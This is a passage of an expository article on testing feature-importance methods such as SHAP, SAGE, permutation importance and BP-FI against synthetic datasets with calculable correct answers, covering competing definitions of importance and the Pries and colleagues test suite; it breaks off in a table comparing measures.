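# Testing feature-importance methods on synthetic data with known answers

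## Feature-importance methods and why they are tested on synthetic data

A feature-importance method gives each input variable in a dataset a numerical score for how much it matters in predicting an outcome. The input variables are called features, and the outcome is the target variable, usually written Y. In a hospital dataset, each row might be a patient, the features might be age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and Y might be whether the patient was alive ten years later. Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023), in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, give two uses for the scores: dropping features that do not matter, which can make a prediction model faster and more accurate, and identifying features that deserve closer study. They also warn that a high score does not mean the feature causes the outcome.

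Some methods return only a ranking or a subset of the features, not a score for each one. *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) distinguishes these three kinds of output. A ranking keeps only the order of the features, and a subset keeps only which features were selected. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 for three features rank the second feature first, and a cut-off just above zero selects the first two. The scores cannot be recovered from the subset, so a test of exact values needs methods that return scores.

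A feature's importance can be global, measured over a whole dataset, or local, measured for a single prediction. Floor area may matter most for the price of flats across a city, while noise may matter more for one flat beside a motorway. Analysts often turn local scores into a global one by averaging their absolute values over all rows.

A score can also describe either the dataset or a model trained on it. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) centres on this distinction. Suppose a dataset records the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both columns carry the same information about Y, but a trained model may use only the Celsius column. A score of zero for Fahrenheit would then describe the model well but the data poorly. The meaning of "model-agnostic" also varies between papers. Pries and colleagues use it for a method that uses no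 prediction model at all, whereas *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it in the more common sense, for a method that works with any trained model.

### The main families of methods

Single-feature association scores measure how strongly one feature alone is associated with Y. The best-known example is correlation. An analyst can also train a model on one feature and record how much better it predicts Y than a constant guess does. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that for a linear model this amounts to the squared correlation. Single-feature scores take little compute, but they miss features that predict Y only in combination. The standard example is the XOR dataset, which has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and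 a Y that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Given either feature alone, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every single-feature score is zero, even though the two features together determine Y.

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled across rows. A perfect model of the XOR dataset is always right, but after either column is shuffled, it is right only half the time. If error means the share of wrong predictions, both features therefore score 0.5. Shuffling breaks the feature's link with the other features as well as its link with Y, so the model has to make predictions for rows that could not occur, such as a newborn weighing 80 kilograms. Conditional versions avoid this by drawing replacement values from those that are plausible given the rest of the row.

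Leave-one-out refitting trains a second model without the feature. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the usual definition of the feature's importance as the smaller model's average loss (prediction error) on test data minus the full model's. The method requires one more round of training per feature. Covert and colleagues object that two perfectly correlated features would both look unimportant, however useful they are. When either one is removed, the model can use the other instead, so the error does not change.

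Tree impurity scores are a by-product of training decision trees. A tree repeatedly splits rows into groups, using one feature per split, and the training algorithm chooses splits that make the groups purer, meaning more uniform in Y. A feature's score is the total improvement in purity from the splits that use it. XGBoost, a widely used library that combines many trees, offers a score of this type called gain.

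### Shapley values

Each family above looks at a feature in one situation, either alone or with all the others present. Shapley-based methods average over every situation in between. The idea comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the features are the players. Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the worth of a set of features S, for example how well someone could predict Y from those features alone. The Shapley value of feature i is

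φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives a feature's average added value over all the orders in which someone could add the features one by one.

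A made-up game with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose floor area alone explains 0.5 of the variation in house prices, the number of rooms alone explains 0.3, and both together explain 0.6. There are two orders. If area comes first it adds 0.5, and rooms then add 0.1. If rooms come first they add 0.3, and area then adds 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives:

- floor area: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.4
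- number of rooms: ½ × 0.3 + ½ × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2

The two values add up to 0.6, the worth of the full set. Scoring each feature alone would give 0.5 for area and 0.3 for rooms, and leave-one-out refitting would give 0.3 and 0.1.

Shapley proved that his rule for dividing the total worth among players is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the values add up to the total and that interchangeable players receive equal amounts. The proof does not specify what the worth should be, and methods that carry Shapley's name define it differently.

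*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a local method. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output when the features in S have their values from one particular row and the rest are unknown. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that row and its average output. SAGE, developed by Covert and colleagues, is a global method. It defines v(S) as how much the features in S reduce the model's loss compared with always predicting the average. Both methods start from a trained model, but if that model is the best possible one and the loss is cross-entropy (a standard loss for predicted probabilities), SAGE's v(S) equals the mutual information between S and Y, which depends only on the data.

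Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of sets of features doubles with each added feature. Thirty features give more than a billion sets, so most software samples some of them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Many of these shortcuts assume that the features are independent.

### One dataset, several answers

Fryer and colleagues ran several methods on 10,000 rows of the XOR dataset. Their paper appeared in its published form in 2021 as *Model independent feature attributions*, with these results:

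| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Shapley values of distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Shapley values of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost models trained on one feature each | 0 | 0 |
| Single-feature dependence measures | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost gain | 1 | 0 |

SHAP gives a feature a score of 3.19, while a Shapley method based on distance correlation gives the same feature 0.265, and the outputs don't show which number is right. The scores differ partly because they are on different scales. SHAP scores are in the units of the model's output, which can have any range. Distance correlation runs from 0, for independence, to 1, which it reaches only when the relation is linear. The two features' scores of 0.265 add up to 0.53, the distance correlation between Y and the pair, even though the pair determines Y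 exactly. A reader who saw only the 0.53 might wrongly conclude that the two features account for only about half of Y.

Dividing each score by its method's total, as Overschie does, would make the first three rows of the table agree at one half for each feature. Gain would still assign all the importance to one feature, even though XGBoost predicted Y perfectly. This is probably because of the order of the splits. The first split in an XOR tree improves almost nothing, because neither feature helps alone, and the whole improvement comes from the split below it, on the other feature. Fryer and colleagues call the result misleading, and they can be confident of this because they built the dataset and know that the two features play the same role.

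On real data nobody has that knowledge. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and humidity. It predicts well, explaining 90% of the variation in the test data. But permutation importance and leave-one-out refitting rank the features differently, with only four features in both top sixes. An analyst who wants to know which feature matters most has no correct ranking to compare them with. Ewald and colleagues also cite a study by Krishna and others, in which practitioners choosing between explanation methods mostly went by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

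Researchers can test a feature ranking on real data without knowing the correct answer. They keep the top-ranked features, train a new model on them and measure how well it predicts. Overschie objects that different papers use different models for this check, so their results are not comparable. The check also does little to test the scores themselves, since two methods that select the same features do equally well whatever scores they assign. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compare evaluation without an external reference to judging a clustering algorithm when the true clusters are unknown.

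### How a synthetic test works

Synthetic data supplies the missing reference, because the researcher writes the process that generates it. A test usually goes through these steps:

1. Choose the correct answer. This means settling what importance is to mean, a notion that Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, call inherently subjective.
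2. Generate a dataset for which that answer holds.
3. Train a model on the data, if the methods under test need one.
4. Run the methods.
5. Compare each output with the correct answer, allowing some tolerance for small numerical errors.
6. Add up the results over datasets and tests.

Ewald and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with five features. The first two are near-copies of each other and unrelated to Y. Y depends on the fourth and fifth, and the fourth is a noisy copy of the third, so the third is linked to Y only through the fourth. If importance means being associated with Y at all, the correct answer is the third, fourth and fifth features. The researchers drew 10,000 rows and trained a linear model with interaction terms and a random forest, both of which explained more than 99% of the variation in held-out data. Training models on one feature at a time identified the right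 three. Permutation importance missed the third feature on both models, and on the linear model it also flagged the two irrelevant ones. The linear model's formula contained 0.36 times the first feature minus 0.36 times the second. Those terms cancel as long as the two columns match, but shuffling one of them breaks the match. The score correctly reflected the model's use of these features but wrongly suggested that they were associated with Y, an error that would be very hard to notice on a real dataset.

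The answer key in that example lists which features matter. This kind of ground truth, fixed by construction, is called planted importance. A simple way to get some is to add columns of random numbers to a real dataset. Overschie describes how analysts use these "probe" variables, discarding any real feature that scores below a probe. Analytic importance is more specific, giving each feature an exact value calculated from the known distribution of the data. For the XOR dataset, if a set of features is worth 1 when it determines Y and 0 when it carries no information about Y, the Shapley formula gives each feature ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. A method that returns 3.19 for both features passes a planted test on this dataset because it marks both as relevant, but it fails an analytic test because neither score is ½.

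Most earlier suites used only the planted kind and tested only whether a method could separate noise features from useful ones. Pries and colleagues reviewed 29 papers with synthetic datasets and describe this as the most common purpose. A few of the papers include comments on which feature should score higher or whether two should tie, but they were not meant to check exact values.

Joris Pries, Guus Berkelmans, Sandjai Bhulai and Rob van der Mei proposed BP-FI, which applies the Shapley formula to a measure of dependence that Berkelmans, Pries and others had developed earlier. The measure runs from 0, when the features carry no information about the target variable, to 1, when they determine it. BP-FI needs no trained model. To compare it with existing methods, they collected every method for categorical target variables that they could find in working R or Python code or could easily write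 themselves. They found 196 base methods, which became 468 when they paired some of them with different learning algorithms. They ran all of them at default settings on 28 small synthetic datasets and applied 18 pass/fail tests, which they derived from properties they had proved for BP-FI.

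## Deciding what the correct importance is

A pass/fail test of a feature-importance method needs correct scores to compare against, and the data alone do not determine them. "Importance" can mean any of several precisely defined quantities, and their values differ on many datasets. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) observes that methods typically differ in how they define importance, not in how they estimate an agreed definition, and says this is why "there is no ground truth for variable importance". No single set of correct scores can therefore serve all purposes. But once a test suite adopts a definition, every feature in a dataset has a correct score, and a method can get it wrong.

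### Four definitions

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, set out four candidates. They start from the predictive value of a set of features S:

v(S) = error of the best constant guess − error of the best possible prediction from the features in S

The best possible prediction assumes full knowledge of how the data arise, so v(S) is a property of the data and not of any trained model. Let N be the set of all features. The importance of feature i can then mean any of these:

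- Structural importance is 1 if the best prediction of Y from all the features depends on feature i, in the sense that no formula using only the other features gives the same predictions. Otherwise it is 0.
- Marginal importance is v({i}), what the feature contributes when used alone.
- Conditional importance is v(N) − v(N \ {i}), what the feature adds once all the others are known.
- Shapley importance is the Shapley value φᵢ from the earlier formula, calculated with this v.

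In the earlier house-price game, floor area has a marginal importance of 0.5, a conditional importance of 0.3 and a Shapley importance of 0.4. These three values are equal only in special cases, such as when Y is a sum of separate contributions from independent features and the loss is squared error.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each definition to a decision. Marginal importance suits someone who wants to know how much a cheap measurement can predict by itself, or which feature could replace the rest when the full set is unavailable. Conditional importance suits a hospital that already has a patient's records and is deciding whether to pay for another test. Shapley importance is for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same underlying thing, and structural importance is for deciding whether a feature belongs in the prediction at all. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an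 R package, notes that conditional association is substantially harder to estimate than marginal association.

### The XOR dataset, with and without a clone

The definitions give very different values on the XOR dataset. Here v again runs from 0 (no information about Y) to 1 (Y fully determined). Marginal importance is 0 for both features and Shapley importance is ½, as before. Conditional importance is 1 for both, because removing either feature leaves no information about Y.

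If we now add a clone, an exact copy of the first feature, a set of features is worth 1 if it contains the other feature and at least one of the clone and the original, and 0 otherwise. The three features can be added in six orders. In four of them, the other feature comes after the clone or the original, so it completes the combination and gets the credit. In the remaining two, it comes first, and the credit goes to the clone in one order and to the original in the other.

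| Definition | XOR (first, second) | XOR with clone (clone, original, other) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Marginal | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Conditional | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

A method that returns (0, 0, 1) on the cloned dataset has calculated conditional importance perfectly, but it gets all three features wrong if the answer key uses Shapley values with a tolerance of 0.01.

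Researchers disagree about whether copying a feature should lower its importance. Pries and colleagues think it natural that the original falls from ½ to 1/6, because information becomes less valuable once it is common knowledge. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, object to this when the purpose is to study a natural phenomenon such as a disease. In their example, Y is 1 when f₁ is 1 and at least one of f₂ and f₃ is 1. With mutual information as v, the Shapley scores are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three copies of f₁ lowers its score to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.18, so the most important feature becomes the least important. A biologist who suspects a certain mechanism and measures many proteins connected with it would lower those proteins' scores by measuring so many.

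Catav and colleagues propose a different score, the largest amount that a feature adds to any set:

max over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In their example, this gives 0.75 to f₁ and 0.25 to each of the others, however many copies of f₁ there are. On the XOR dataset with a clone, it gives 1 to all three features.

### Credit for a proxy

Exact copies are rare outside test suites, but proxies are common. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example with two independent features, Z and W, each following a standard normal distribution. The target is Y = ZW + noise. A third feature, Q, plays no part in producing Y but is a proxy for Z. It equals ρZ plus independent noise, with the noise scaled so that the correlation between Q and Z is ρ.

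None of the three features predicts Y alone, because without the other factor the product is as likely to be positive as negative. Together Z and W explain everything except the noise, and v(N) is 1. If Z is missing, Q can partly replace it, and W and Q together are worth ρ². For a correlation of 0.8 the scores are:

| Definition | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
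| Conditional | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.287 | 0.607 | 0.107 |

Q gets Shapley credit in only one of the six orders, when it is added after W and before Z. It then adds ρ² = 0.64, and a sixth of that is 0.107. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen conclude that giving shared Shapley credit to a proxy is not an error, although any credit for Q is an error under the conditional definition.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a simpler case. They took two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.6 and made Y a multiple of the first. Over 100 repetitions with 10,000 rows each, SAGE gave the second feature a score above zero. That feature's exact Shapley importance is 18% of the variation in Y, the average of the 36% (0.6²) it explains alone and the 0% it adds after the first feature. A positive score is therefore correct if the target is Shapley importance. Reyero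 Lobo and colleagues regard such scores as potential false discoveries, because a scientist might conclude that the second feature has a role of its own. They object to the definition of importance, but a benchmark that labelled the second feature "irrelevant" would count the positive score as an error by the software.

When features depend on one another, Shapley importance also depends on how the features outside S are treated. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) compares three versions on simulated data with four features. Each version divides the same total, 0.88 of the variation in Y, among the features. The first fills in missing features as though they were independent of the known ones, and gives feature D 0.66 and feature G 0.11. The second accounts for the dependence between features, and gives D 0.50 and G 0.25. The third, an asymmetric version, counts only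 feature orderings that follow an assumed direction of influence. It gives D 0.26 and G 0.48, which reverses their ranking. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that the first two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is preferable in every case. The definition of v(S) given above corresponds to the second version.

### The measure of predictive value

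The definitions specify how to combine the values v(S) but not how to measure predictive value, and the choice of measure can change the answer just as much. In the first dataset in Pries and colleagues' suite, Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃, where the three features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. BP-FI gives each feature one third.

Explained variance gives a different result. A fair binary feature has a variance of ¼, and multiplying the feature by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number. The three terms therefore contribute ¼, 1 and 4, for a total of 21/4. Their shares are 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, or about 5%, 19% and 76%.

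The two answers differ because the Berkelmans-Pries measure uses only the probabilities of Y's values and ignores the distances between them. Y has eight equally likely values, 0 to 7, and knowing any one feature rules out four of them. If Y is a product code, equal thirds make sense, since confusing code 0 with code 4 is no worse than confusing it with code 1. If Y is a price, an error of 4 is worse than an error of 1, so the shares of explained variance are more useful. The choice of measure also affects whether the definitions of importance agree. On this dataset, each feature's marginal, conditional and Shapley importance are equal under explained variance, but they are 4/7, 1/7 and 1/3 under the Berkelmans-Pries measure.

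Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, would favor explained variance. One of their proposed axioms requires that a feature's importance in a linear formula be its squared coefficient, which gives 1, 4 and 16. They consider the coefficient a clear and unambiguous measure, but acknowledge that this is debatable. BP-FI passes every test in the suite, but would fail on the first dataset if this axiom defined the correct answers.

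Explained variance is only one of several standard choices. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines importance as the loss in the best achievable predictiveness when a feature is left out. Its examples of predictiveness measures also include classification accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well predictions rank positive cases above negative ones. The choice of measure can decide whether a feature matters. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite an example in which Y follows a normal distribution with mean X₁ and variance X₂. Under squared error, the best prediction is X₁, so X₂ has no importance. X₂ does matter under a measure that scores the whole predicted distribution, because it determines how uncertain the prediction should be.

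### Null importance

A planted test avoids some of these difficulties because it requires only a list of relevant and irrelevant features. But "irrelevant" has several meanings too. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, build a framework around them, in which a "null importance" is an exact statement of what it means for a feature not to matter. They distinguish five main notions:

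- marginal: the feature alone is statistically independent of Y
- conditional: the feature carries no information about Y beyond what the other features carry
- risk-based: removing the feature does not raise the lowest error that a chosen class of models can reach
- functional: the prediction function does not depend on the feature
- causal: setting the feature to a different value by intervention does not change the distribution of Y

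They prove that some of these notions coincide under certain conditions. The functional and conditional notions agree if Y is an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the features and no feature is redundant given the others. Redundancy breaks the agreement. If X₂ is a copy of X₁ and Y = ½X₁ + ½X₂, the formula uses both features, but removing either one loses no information.

The risk-based and conditional notions agree if the model class contains the true distribution and the loss scores the whole predicted distribution. They can disagree if the models are linear. For example, if Y = X₁² and X₂ = X₁², then X₂ adds no information to X₁, but removing X₂ raises the error because a linear model cannot square X₁.

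Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when a feature's values are assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. If the features are independent of each other, a conditionally irrelevant feature is also marginally irrelevant. However, a marginally irrelevant feature can still be conditionally relevant, as the XOR dataset shows.

Raskutti and colleagues then built ten synthetic mechanisms to see how much this matters in practice. Each had 18 features, 12 of which were pure noise. For every mechanism they generated seven datasets at each of three sizes: 50, 500 and 5,000 rows. In three mechanisms (a linear sum, a sum of squares and a sum of products of pairs), the six other features are relevant under every notion. The remaining seven separate the notions, and the paper classifies their features as follows:

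| Mechanism | Features in question | Irrelevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of pairs, as in XOR | all six | marginal | conditional, risk-based, functional, causal |
| Near-copies that Y does not use | the copies | conditional, risk-based, functional, causal | marginal |
| Hidden common causes | all six | causal | marginal, conditional, risk-based, functional |
| Chains, with only the last link affecting Y directly | earlier links | conditional, risk-based, functional | marginal, causal |
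| Near-copies that Y does use | the copies | conditional, risk-based, causal | marginal, functional |
| Squared proxies, with linear models | the proxies | conditional, functional, causal | marginal, risk-based |
| Features that affect only the spread of Y | those features | risk-based, functional | marginal, conditional, causal |

An answer key can be wrong even when its designers choose a definition carefully. Two of the causal entries do not fit the paper's own definition. In the parity mechanism, fixing one feature while its partner stays random does not change the distribution of Y, so the feature should count as causally irrelevant. Where Y's formula uses both a feature and its near-copy, intervening on the copy changes Y, so the copy should count as causally relevant.

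The researchers calculated each method's scores once, then measured what share went to irrelevant features under each notion of irrelevance. Correlation gave importance to the unused near-copies, which is correct under the marginal notion and wrong under the other four. Knockoffs, a selection method that compares each feature with an artificial counterpart, gave those copies almost no importance. SAGE did worse than every other method on the chains, because earlier links help to predict Y in any set that lacks the later ones. Those links are irrelevant under the conditional notion but relevant under the marginal one, so whether the same scores look bad or good depends on the notion used.

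Some failures had causes other than the choice of notion. Leave-one-out refitting should detect the parity features, since removing one makes Y harder to predict, but it missed them because the trained models had not learned the interaction. MinSHAP, which scores a feature by the smallest amount it adds to any set, gave zero to every feature in the parity and product mechanisms. A feature in these mechanisms adds nothing until its partner is present, so its minimum is always zero. The mechanisms therefore violate a condition that MinSHAP needs for a zero score to mean conditional irrelevance.

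Raskutti and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should compare methods only if they are known to target the same notion of irrelevance. The suite by Pries and colleagues breaks this rule, since it scores correlations, permutation scores, tree scores and Shapley methods against the same correct answers. On the XOR dataset, correlation gives zeros, which are correct as marginal importance, but the suite counts them as wrong. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen come much closer to following the rule. They pair each of their three numerical definitions with a method designed to estimate it, and compare prediction models instead of importance methods.

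Applying the rule strictly would also exclude some useful comparisons. An analyst who wants Shapley importance but can only compute correlations would benefit from knowing how much the two differ. A mixed benchmark can measure this difference, provided it reports a failure as a mismatch with Shapley importance and not as a defect in correlation.

### Are some answers binding on every method?

Other researchers think some answers are so natural that every method should give them. Pries and colleagues believe that each dataset should have one unique assignment of importance. They argue that the two features in the XOR dataset should score ½ each, because the features play the same role, so their scores should be equal, and together they determine Y, so the scores should add up to 1. All four definitions give the features equal scores, but the two conditional scores add up to 2. Verdinelli and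 Wasserman see no clear reason why importance should add up in this way, particularly when features interact.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a single "minimal axiom": a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is conditionally irrelevant. They intend it to leave room for different views on everything else. BP-FI follows a different rule: a feature scores zero if and only if it is null-independent, meaning that it adds nothing to any set of features. The proxy Q is conditionally irrelevant but not null-independent, because it adds something to W. Q must therefore score zero under the minimal axiom and nonzero under the BP-FI rule, so no method can satisfy both. For the minimal axiom, Reyero Lobo and colleagues also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes datasets with clones. They suggest filtering out repeated features first.

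*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) offers another definition, which ties importance to a feature's statistical association with Y. This definition conflicts with the minimal axiom when applied to suppressor variables, which have no association with Y but improve predictions when combined with another feature.

Catav and colleagues also start from requirements that sound reasonable. A feature's importance should be at least what it adds when all the other features are present, removing other features should never raise it, and it should be no larger than the first two requirements make necessary. They prove that only their largest-added-value score meets all three. Shapley importance fails the second, because removing the clone from the XOR dataset raises the original's score from 1/6 to 1/2.

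Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, prove that no method can meet these three requirements along with a fourth natural one, that global values and scores are the averages of the local ones. For example, suppose that in one row a feature adds 1 when used alone and 0 after a second feature, while in another row it adds 0 alone and 1 after the second feature. Its largest added value is 1 in each row, so the average of its local scores is 1. But averaged over the rows, the feature adds ½ in either position, so its global score is ½. Each requirement looks harmless by itself, but no method could pass a test suite that included all four.

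Pries and colleagues call the BP-FI values on their datasets "natural and defendable", but concede that "it remains subjective what one considers to be the 'correct' FI values".

Some of their answers depend less on the choice of definition than others. All four definitions give zero to a constant feature, and none depends on the order of the columns. The answers for the probability dataset, in which the first feature determines the outcome with probability p and the second does so otherwise, are also fairly safe. The first feature alone is worth p, the second alone is worth 1−p, and the two together are worth 1. Marginal, conditional and Shapley importance are therefore all p and 1−p, and so is the largest added value. The shares stay the same if explained variance or mutual information replaces the Berkelmans-Pries measure. None of these definitions supports dividing importance in other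 proportions on this dataset, but some do support giving each XOR feature 0 or 1 instead of ½.

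## Generating datasets whose importances can be calculated

Calculating exact feature importances requires the probability of every combination of feature values and Y, and a measure of how strongly Y depends on a set of features. The designer of a synthetic dataset chooses the probabilities. Pries and colleagues use the Berkelmans-Pries dependence as the measure, which serves as v(S) in the Shapley formula for BP-FI.

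### The Berkelmans-Pries dependence measure

The measure compares the probabilities of Y's values before and after someone learns the value of X, which can be one feature or a set of features. Let p(y) be the probability that Y = y, and p(y|x) the same probability given that X = x. For discrete variables, the average shift is

UD(X, Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ | p(y|x) − p(y) |

Learning Y itself produces the largest possible shift, so dividing by it gives a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

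Dep(Y|X) = UD(X, Y) / UD(Y, Y)

If Y is constant, the denominator is zero and the dependence is undefined.

In *The BP Dependency Function*, Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022) use a small example to argue that dependence should not be symmetric. X is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and Y records whether X is odd or even. X determines Y, so Dep(Y|X) = 1. In the other direction, learning that X is odd raises the probabilities of 1 and 3 from ¼ to ½ and lowers those of 2 and 4 to zero, a total shift of 1. Learning X exactly would shift the probabilities by 1½, so Dep(X|Y) = 1 ÷ 1½ = ⅔.

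Asymmetry is one of eight properties on their list for a good dependence measure. Another is that relabelling the values of either variable does not change the measured dependence, which is why the measure ignores distances between Y's values.

When Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the dependence is twice the best achievable accuracy, minus 1. This is because, if the probability of Y = 1 given x is q, the shift is 2|q − ½| and the best guess is right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. The dependence is 0 if the best guess is right half the time, ½ if it is right 75% of the time, and 1 if it is always right.

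This also explains a weakness that Pries and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair binary features. When X₂ is 0, Y is 1 with probability ¾. When X₂ is 1, that probability is ⅜ or ⅛, depending on X₁. X₁ adds information about Y that X₂ lacks, but Y's dependence on the features is ½ with or without it. When X₂ is 1, one value of X₁ moves the probability toward ½ by as much as the other moves it away, and the best guess is right 75% of the time with or without X₁. Explained variance does rise, from 25% to about 28%.

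### The probability dataset, step by step

In the main text of Pries and colleagues, the probability dataset has three independent random ingredients. A selector S is 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, and Z₁ and Z₂ are each 0 or 2 with equal probability. The features and the target variable are

X₁ = Z₁ + (S − 1),  X₂ = Z₂ + (S − 1),  Y = X_S / 2, rounded down

When S is 1, both features are even and Y depends on X₁. When S is 2, both are odd and Y depends on X₂. Either feature therefore reveals which of the two is in use. The importances follow in a few steps:

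1. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever S is. Learning Y shifts each of the two probabilities by ½, so UD(Y, Y) = 1.
2. With probability p, X₁ is even. It then determines Y, which is a shift of 1.
3. With probability 1 − p, X₁ is odd. Y then depends on Z₂, about which X₁ contains no information, so the shift is 0.
4. The average shift is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so v({1}) = p. By the same reasoning, v({2}) = 1 − p.
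5. The two features together determine Y, so v({1, 2}) = 1.
6. The Shapley importance of X₁ is ½ × p + ½ × [1 − (1 − p)] = p, which leaves 1 − p for X₂.

Mutual information and explained variance give the same result. Y contains one bit of uncertainty, and X₁ removes all of it with probability p and none otherwise, so the mutual information is p bits. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is exactly right with probability p and is ½ otherwise. These predictions have variance p/4 and Y has variance ¼, so X₁ explains a fraction p of Y's variance.

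The definitions of importance agree too, because X₁ adds p whether it comes first or second, so the dataset is a fair test of a method's scale. If a method returns 0.069 for X₁ when p = 0.1, it may well have measured mutual information with natural logarithms instead of bits, since 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069. In that case, its definition of importance is fine, but its units differ from those in the answer key. A method can also fail because it detects only linear relationships. For example, Pearson's correlation between X₁ and Y is p/√(1 + p(1 − p)), which is 0.447 when p = 0.5.

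However, the dataset does not test interactions, because scoring each feature alone gives the right answer. Pries and colleagues found that three of the five methods that were right on every probability dataset gave only zeros on the XOR dataset.

The probability dataset resembles a requirement that Berkelmans and colleagues had already placed on their measure. If someone observes one of several independent variables, picked at random, the dependence of each variable on the observed value must equal the probability of picking that variable. The answer key does not simply favour their measure, however, because odd and even values in the dataset reveal which variable was picked, and this brings the Berkelmans-Pries dependence, explained variance and mutual information into agreement. In the requirement, the observer does not know which variable was picked, and the three measures disagree. For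 two fair coins picked with equal probability, the Berkelmans-Pries dependence is 0.5, explained variance is 0.25 and mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

### The 28 datasets

The suite has six families of datasets. In the table, "irrelevant" features are null-independent, and the expected values follow the order of the columns.

| Family | No. | Features | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary system: Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃ | 1 | X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
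| | 2 | clone of X₁, X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.202, 0.202, 0.298, 0.298 |
| | 3 | as 2, then Y² | 0.148, 0.148, 0.183, 0.183, 0.338 |
| | 4 | as 2, then Y², Y³ | 0.117, 0.117, 0.136, 0.136, 0.248, 0.248 |
| | 5 | the features of 4 in a different order | as in 4, reordered to match |
| Null-independent system: Y unrelated to the features | 6 | three irrelevant | 0, 0, 0 |
| | 7 | three irrelevant, one constant | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
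| Increasing bins: features are Y rounded down to a grid | 8 | 10, 50, 1,000 bins | 0.297, 0.342, 0.361 |
| | 9 | 10, 20, 50, 100, 1,000 bins | 0.179, 0.193, 0.204, 0.208, 0.216 |
| | 10 | 1,000, 50, 10 bins, clone of the first | 0.262, 0.253, 0.223, 0.262 |
| Dependent system: Y equals the first feature | 11 | Y, two irrelevant | 1, 0, 0 |
| | 12 | Y, Y², one irrelevant | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| | 13 | Y, Y², Y³ | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
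| XOR | 14 | X₁, X₂ | 0.5, 0.5 |
| | 15 | X₁ only | 0 |
| | 16 | clone of X₁, X₁, X₂ | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 |
| | 17 | X₁, X₂, one irrelevant | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Probability: p = 0, 0.1, …, 1 | 18–28 | X₁, X₂ | p, 1 − p |

A reader can check these values by hand. In Dataset 2, for example, one binary feature has a value of 4/7, two different ones 6/7, and all three 1. X₁ is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, and it adds nothing if its clone came earlier. It therefore adds 4/7 if it comes first, 2/7 with probability ⅔ if it comes second, 1/7 with probability ⅓ if it comes third, and nothing if it comes fourth. The average over the four positions is ¼ × (4/7 + 4/21 + 1/21) = 17/84, or 0.202.

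Not all of these values are as neutral as those of the probability datasets. In the increasing-bins family, Y has 1,000 equally likely values. The ten-bin feature alone has a Berkelmans-Pries dependence of 0.89. It explains 99% of Y's variance, because knowing the bin gives a good approximation of Y, but it supplies only 32% of Y's information in bits, because more than a hundred values remain possible. The choice of measure therefore changes the Shapley shares in Dataset 8:

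| Measure | 10 bins | 50 bins | 1,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
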